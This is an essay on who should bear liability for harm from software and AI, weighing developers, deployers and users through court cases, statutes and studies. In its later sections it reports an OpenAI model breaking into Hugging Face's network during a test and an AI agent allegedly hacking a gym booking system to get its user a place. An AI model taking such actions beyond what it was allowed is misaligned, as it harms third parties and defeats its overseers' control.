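Giving customers better information might avoid the problems with liability. In *Avoiding Liability*, Shostack looks for a security equivalent of the used-car warranty, which a dealer can offer cheaply on a good car but not on a bad one. A vendor could signal quality by publishing a review by a well-known expert, or the results of a program that scans its code for common mistakes. Shostack acknowledges weaknesses in both. An expert who wants more work may go easy on the product, and vendors would fix whatever the scanner flags, including harmless code. He also expects buyers to ignore security when a product does something that no rival can. He suggests that liability may suit those products better, while signals suit mature markets in which the products are much alike.

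Britain has tried both signals and liability in the same market. From October 2023, a year before the reimbursement rule, the PSR published figures on how well the largest banks handled these scams. Frontier Economics found no clear evidence that customers left the banks that did badly. Banks rarely gave the figures as a main reason for spending money on prevention, but they did give the reimbursement rule as one. Software buyers may behave differently from bank customers, but they are unlikely to get a much clearer signal about security than a published fraud rate. Signals also don't protect people who are harmed by a product someone else chose.

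The other alternative is regulation. In *Regulation, Liability, and Computer Security*, Schneier (2005) linked to an essay by the computer scientist Nancy Leveson that favored it, and he called its argument "worth thinking about some more". The essay, reprinted in IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* (2021), compares software to the high-pressure steam engine. Explosions on American steamboats killed 2,562 people in 233 accidents between 1816 and 1848. Britain and the United States passed laws that required compensation for the families of passengers killed through neglect, but the explosions continued. In 1852 Congress regulated steamboat boilers directly, and accidents fell. It did not regulate locomotive or factory boilers, and they continued to explode.

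This is evidence against relying on liability alone, though Leveson doesn't report how often families sued or how much they received. The history also fits the principle better than it first appears to. For decades nobody understood why boilers exploded, so early safety devices often failed. People mostly blamed owners and operators, who understood little about the machines, and seldom blamed the engineers who designed them. The compensation laws gave people a reason to prevent explosions before anyone knew how. That knowledge came partly from a six-year study by the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia, which used apparatus bought by the government.

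Software makers are in a better position, since they know how to prevent many common flaws. But they have to deal with attackers, and one of Schneier's readers objected that nobody was trying to make the boilers explode. Because attackers change their methods, a detailed rulebook goes out of date. Regulation therefore seems most useful for precautions that everyone knows are worth taking, and liability for those that only the vendor can identify.

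### What lawmakers did

The Biden administration's National Cybersecurity Strategy of March 2023 came close to adopting Schneier's principle. It called for placing responsibility on those most able to prevent harm, rather than on users or on the volunteers whose open-source code ends up in commercial products. It proposed a law to stop powerful software makers from disclaiming all liability in their contracts, with a safe harbor for companies that develop software securely. Congress passed no such law before the administration left office in January 2025. That June, President Trump canceled a Biden plan to make the government's software suppliers submit proof of secure development.

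The European Union went further in October 2024, when it adopted Directive 2024/2853. The directive treats software as a product, so a software maker is strictly liable for harm caused by a defect. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. If a country misses the deadline, victims can't simply rely on the directive against a private company.

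Several of its provisions address the objections above. A victim can claim the full amount from any liable company, and the companies then divide the cost among themselves. A maker is still liable if a hacker exploited the flaw, but a court may reduce the payment if the victim was careless. The directive exempts free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a product it sells is liable for defects in it. Small software makers get less protection. A manufacturer that uses their component can agree not to recover its losses from them, but a victim can still sue them.

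The directive covers fewer kinds of harm than Schneier's proposal. Individuals can claim for death, injury, damaged property and the loss of data they don't use for work. Businesses can't claim at all, and nobody can claim for a purely financial loss. The directive would therefore exclude most of the harm from a flaw that let thieves empty bank accounts, and most of the million dollars in Johnson's example.

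## Who can fix an AI risk: the developer, the deployer or the user

Schneier's two AI essays of 2026 argue for placing liability on different parties. *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (Schneier and Sanders, June 2026) argues that an AI agent acts for its deployer, the person or company using it. A company is liable for what its human staff write and sign, so it should also be liable when an AI does the same work. Otherwise it could avoid liability for mistakes by replacing people with software. *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not* (Schneier, November 2026) argues that words no person chose are a product, and that the company that built the model should be liable for them.

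The two positions hold the same company liable in most of the examples, because Google, OpenAI and xAI built the models they offer to the public. They can differ in a case that both essays cite. Air Canada's customer-service chatbot promised a passenger a discount, which the airline later withdrew. Air Canada argued before a Canadian tribunal in 2024 that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, and lost. If another company built the chatbot, the airline would be liable under the June essay, while the builder would be liable under the November essay, taken literally.

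Neither essay mentions Schneier's older test of who is best placed to reduce the risk, but it gives a better answer. Air Canada knew its own fares and could have checked the chatbot's answers against them. A developer with thousands of business customers can't know every refund policy. But if a model invents facts wherever anyone uses it, the developer can work on the problem once, with far less effort than thousands of deployers would need to work around it.

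An injured passenger can't be expected to know which company failed. The deployer could pay the victim and then, if the model was at fault, recover the money from the developer, depending on their contract. In *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, Ball (2025) argues that contracts are the best way for the parties to a deal to divide foreseeable losses. He imagines AI systems negotiating the terms, so that a developer might cover more of a florist's risk than a hospital's. Participating developers would be shielded from lawsuits over harm.

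A reader objected that this misses the main question, because a bystander injured by an AI has no contract with anyone. Ball's contracts could include compensation for third parties, but the bystander would depend on terms two strangers had agreed to, and would have lost the right to sue the developer.

### A false summary

On May 28, 2026, a regional court in Munich granted a publishing house an interim injunction against Google. According to Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Google's AI Overviews, the summaries it shows with search results, had wrongly described the publisher as running subscription scams under shifting names. Bastian (2026) reports on the news site The Decoder that the court treated the summary as Google's own content and rejected the defense that users can check the facts themselves. Google said in June that it would appeal.

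A reader could check the summary in a few minutes but has little reason to, because the publisher bears the harm. The publisher can't edit the summary. Only Google can do anything useful about the risk, so the principle would make Google liable, as the court did.

Liability could cost Google a lot. Schneier and Sanders cite tests that found mistakes in about 10% of the summaries, which they calculate is 16,000 wrong summaries a second, assuming every search produces a summary. They accept that liability might make some AI products unprofitable. Google might lower the cost, for example by leaving out summaries when people search for a named person or business. A false accusation in one of those summaries harms someone other than the searcher, while a mistake such as a wrong cooking time mostly harms the person who asked.

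### When the person in charge has little control

Segal argues that with AI, the person who looks like the cheapest cost avoider often doesn't control the risk. A doctor, a driver or a loan officer makes the last decision, but the danger may come from a model they can't inspect. Segal would put liability on the "Best Algorithmic Risk Governor", the party best able to observe, evaluate and manage the risk across all uses of the system. The signs of such a party are control over the training data, the model's design and the monitoring.

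Suppose a diagnostic tool misses a disease in one patient out of 500. A doctor may never notice, but a company that collects results from a hundred hospitals could. Segal presents this as the end of the cheapest cost avoider, which seems too strong. Calabresi never said that the party nearest the accident was the one to choose. Courts could often rely on that assumption before, but they can't with AI.

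Companies can also keep a person in charge to protect themselves from liability. Kessler (2026), in the *Wall Street Journal* column *The Real AI Fear*, notes that BMW and Mercedes won German approval in 2024 for systems that let drivers take their eyes off the road. In 2026 both paused them in favor of systems that require a driver to stay ready. The companies cited costs, but Kessler suspects liability, since a court would probably blame the carmaker for a crash if the driver was allowed to look away, but blame the driver if the system required them to stay ready. Kessler is guessing at the companies' motives, but if liability follows formal control, a company does have a reason to keep a human formally in control, even one who can't supervise the machine well.

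*Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* (Logue, 2026) proposes that manufacturers and deployers pay for every physical injury that arises from the use of their AI systems, regardless of fault. They would pay under a federal scheme like workers' compensation, with fixed benefits and no lawsuits. Logue argues for this partly because he sees the company as the cheapest *deterrable* cost avoider, meaning the one that can prevent injuries at the lowest cost among those who would respond to the threat of paying. He argues that consumers don't respond, partly because health insurers charge them the same whatever AI products they use. Schneier made a similar point about bank customers and their passwords.

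Logue also requires that companies be able to insure the remaining risk, so he wouldn't extend the scheme to financial advice. A market crash hits all of an AI adviser's clients at once, and no adviser can prevent it. The adviser should still pay for negligent advice and for mistakes in carrying out a client's orders.

### Deliberate misuse

Wentworth (2023), in *Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, would hold manufacturers liable even for deliberate misuse, which the user could easily have avoided. If enough people use a product, some will misuse it whatever the penalty, so only a change in design can reduce the total harm. AI companies would be liable for deepfakes, which are fabricated images or recordings of real people, and for reports that employees fake with a language model. Wentworth expects that the companies would then cut off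 the worst users and make their safeguards harder to evade. If customers valued a product more than the harm it did, the company could keep selling it and raise the price to cover the damages.

Wentworth's rule of thumb is that liability should usually fall on whoever can most cheaply prevent the problem. This is nearly Schneier's principle, but Wentworth derives it from Coase, and neither he nor Ball mentions Schneier. Segal starts from Calabresi and Hirschoff, and Logue uses Calabresi's term. Schneier's 2026 essays cite none of this legal theory, so he and these writers seem to have reached similar positions on AI largely independently.

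Several commenters thought Wentworth had misapplied the rule. One distinguished accidents from deliberate misuse. In Wentworth's example, pilots kept retracting the landing gear by accident because its lever was identical to the one beside it, and putting a small rubber wheel on the lever fixed the problem permanently, whereas a malicious user will look for a way around each new safeguard. Another commenter thought the victim was more often the one who could prevent the harm most cheaply, since locking up an heirloom costs less than designing a backpack that can't carry stolen heirlooms. That is true of heirlooms, but people can't stop others from using their faces in deepfakes.

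The better argument for making the company pay is that the misuser often can't. *Liability regimes for AI* (Erdil, 2024) explains this with guns. If the shop is liable for shootings, it can require buyers to carry insurance, and insurers will charge risky buyers more or turn them away. Bargaining along the supply chain passes the cost to the buyer. This doesn't work if only the shooter is liable, because most shooters can't pay the damages a court would award. A law requiring them to buy insurance wouldn't help, since someone who steals a gun will ignore it. In reply to the criticism about malice, Wentworth proposed that the maker pay first and then sue the misuser. The misuser would then pay for small harms, and the maker would pay for most of a large one.

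A skeptic asked whether the principle meant Boeing should have gone bankrupt over the September 11 attacks. The principle puts liability on whoever can fix the risk, and airlines and airports were better placed than Boeing to keep hijackers off the planes. An AI company that runs its own model can do more to prevent misuse than Boeing could. It can see what users ask for and close their accounts, so it makes sense to hold it liable when it ignores obvious abuse. The case for liability is weaker when a request looked innocent, such as a photograph edit that the user later passed off as real.

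### A break-in during a test

In July 2026 an OpenAI model hacked the network of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during what Schneier calls a poorly controlled experiment. OpenAI was both developer and deployer, and no customer was involved. It chose the test and the limits on what the model could reach, so it was clearly best placed to prevent the hack. Hugging Face could have hardened its network, but it had no way of knowing about the test. The likely precautions, such as cutting the model off from the internet or watching it more closely, would have taken OpenAI some engineering time and perhaps made the test less realistic.

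A court still might not make OpenAI pay. In *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (Axios, 2026), the law professor Ryan Calo says that American courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if the courts see AI as socially useful. A victim would then have to prove negligence while the norms for careful AI testing are still emerging.

*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) defends negligence as the main basis for AI liability but would make it easier to prove. If a model does something closely analogous to a crime or an intentional wrong, the victim could take the case to a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless. This rule suits the Hugging Face case well, because the victim can show that a break-in happened, but the developer holds the records that explain why.

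Liability is harder to assign when a user gives the instructions. Axios describes an Australian who asked an AI agent for a place in a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped someone else from the class. Schneier and Sanders say an agent acts for the "person or organization" that deploys it, which could make the user liable. But the user could have prevented the hack only by watching the agent's every step, which would leave little reason to use one. The company that trained the model or gave the agent its powers could have prevented it for all its users at once.

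### An open model that someone else has changed

Some developers release models for anyone to download, modify and run. Suppose a stranger retrains one to remove its safeguards, and a customer of a cloud company uses the retrained model to defraud people. The original developer can't see this happening, close the customer's account or recall the copies. It can take useful precautions only before release, such as testing how easily others could remove the safeguards, leaving dangerous material out of the training data, or deciding not to release the model. The stranger could have prevented the harm simply by leaving the safeguards in place, but may be anonymous or unable to pay damages. The cloud company can shut the operation down once it learns of the fraud.

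The principle therefore puts responsibility on different parties at different times. The developer should answer for dangers it could have found before release, the stranger for removing the safeguards, and the cloud company for ignoring clear warnings. A business that builds the modified model into a product can test that product, so it should answer for it, much as the EU directive holds companies liable for free software in the products they sell.

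Strict liability could deter the original developer from releasing a model that would benefit society overall. Suppose a release is worth $100 million to society, of which the developer receives $10 million, and misuse will cause $20 million of harm. Society would gain $80 million, but a strictly liable developer would lose $10 million and so wouldn't release the model. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence partly because it takes more account of benefits to outsiders. But if a court finds the release reasonable, the victims bear the $20 million loss unless someone else can pay.

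### How jurors divide the blame

A Colorado statute that takes effect on January 1, 2027 divides fault between developers and deployers according to how much each was to blame (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026). It applies only to claims under the state's antidiscrimination law about important decisions that an automated system influenced, so it covers none of the four harms above. Someone must still decide how much each company was to blame.

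Nguyen and colleagues tested how ordinary people make that kind of decision. They recruited 199 Americans online and gave each two of four stories, about a fake kidnapping, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and lost data. Participants divided the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system. The researchers then told them that an AI can't legally be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three.

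Of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks on both stories, 69 (36%) had put some blame on the AI. In 73% of the answers that had blamed the AI, at least some of that blame went to the victim or the user rather than to the deployer.

The 73% figure overstates how erratic the jurors were. Three participants each gave the victim 10% of the fault, the deployer 40%, the user 35% and the AI 15%. One then moved the AI's whole 15% to the deployer. Another scaled up the other three shares in proportion, to 12% for the victim, 47% for the deployer and 41% for the user. This answer counts toward the 73%, although the participant's view of the three parties' relative fault hadn't changed. The third ended with 25% for the victim, 30% for the deployer and 45% for the user, so the deployer's share fell. Shifts like the third participant's, which go beyond simple rescaling, occurred in 27%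 of the answers.

Another result is more encouraging for Schneier's principle. Participants also judged whether each party had caused the harm, had an obligation to prevent it and was able to prevent it. When two parties had both caused the harm by accident, participants assigned at least as much fault to the one with more of the obligation and ability in 84% of comparisons. Shuffling the fault shares at random would give 58%. Jurors may therefore apply something like the principle without being told to.

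The researchers propose letting a victim collect the full compensation from any careless deployer or user, which would help when blame shifts to a user with no money but not when it shifts to the victim. They found little sign that jurors would abuse such a rule by inventing fault. When they explained legal rules with sharp thresholds and showed the money at stake, only 10 of 258 answers crossed a threshold, compared with 3 of 131 in a control group. But the participants read short stories on their own, with no lawyers or other jurors to persuade them. The researchers also left the division between developer and deployer to contracts between the two, so the study can't show how Colorado's rule will work.

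### Can liability replace regulation?

Kessler thinks liability is much more effective than regulation at making companies safe. In September 2026 the investors Joe Lonsdale and David Sacks promoted a similar view. Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, replied that aviation has and needs both liability and regulation. At a Senate hearing in 2023, Senator Josh Hawley had asked Marcus why Congress shouldn't simply let people sue. When Marcus answered that litigation can take a decade or more and that nobody knew how some existing laws applied to AI, Hawley asked whether Congress would be any faster.

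Hawley had a point, since Congress still hasn't passed a statute on AI agents. But the Air Canada passenger won under ordinary law, and Marcus goes too far in saying that liability is pointless without the right regulation. Some AI companies would like regulation to replace liability, which would also be a mistake. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), law professor Zephyr Teachout accuses them of seeking a special regulator and a ban on state AI laws to escape the law that already applies to them.

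Ramakrishnan gives a stronger reason to want both. A developer that looks for a new danger and finds one has created evidence for a future lawsuit, so the threat of liability can discourage companies from investigating risks or disclosing them. Schneier's argument assumes that a company that has to pay for a harm will want to learn how to prevent it, but here the company may prefer not to know. Ramakrishnan wants the government or independent experts to have the power to make sure that developers investigate.

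Some harms would also be too large for any company to pay for. *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design* (Baker, 2026) quotes an example from Ball in which a criminal uses an Anthropic model for a cyberattack that does $5 trillion of damage, while the company is worth $800 billion. Anthropic could pay for at most 16% of the damage, so even one of the largest AI companies would be judgment-proof, like Johnson's small software vendor.

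Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* proposes strict liability for creating powerful AI, like the liability for blasting with dynamite, but concedes that no court could enforce a large enough judgment after a catastrophe. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI suggests charging for the risk earlier, when an AI causes a small harm that could easily have been a catastrophe. The court would then add punitive damages to the compensation for the victim's loss.

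If poor containment creates a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of the $5 trillion disaster, the expected loss is $5 billion a year, but a company worth $800 billion expects to pay only $0.8 billion of it. If the same weakness also causes ten minor break-ins a year, an extra $420 million in damages for each would cover the difference. Damages set this way would only make the company pay for the risk it created, whereas Wentworth opposes punitive damages because they work like a ban. But the court would need to know the chance of a disaster that has never happened. The Institute for Law & AI also points out that some disasters may come without any smaller accidents first, and that developers might move to countries with weaker liability.

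Ball concedes that his contracts wouldn't cover catastrophes and that liability gives companies only a weak incentive to prevent them. He suggests that collective insurance, like the federally supported scheme for nuclear power, may eventually help. California has turned to disclosure. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed S.B. 1047, a bill that dealt with liability for AI harms. A year later he signed S.B. 53, which requires large AI companies to report their risks and safeguards (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025, *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*). The new law's fines are tiny compared with the damage from a catastrophe, so its value will depend mostly on whether the reports reveal dangers that companies would otherwise have kept secret.
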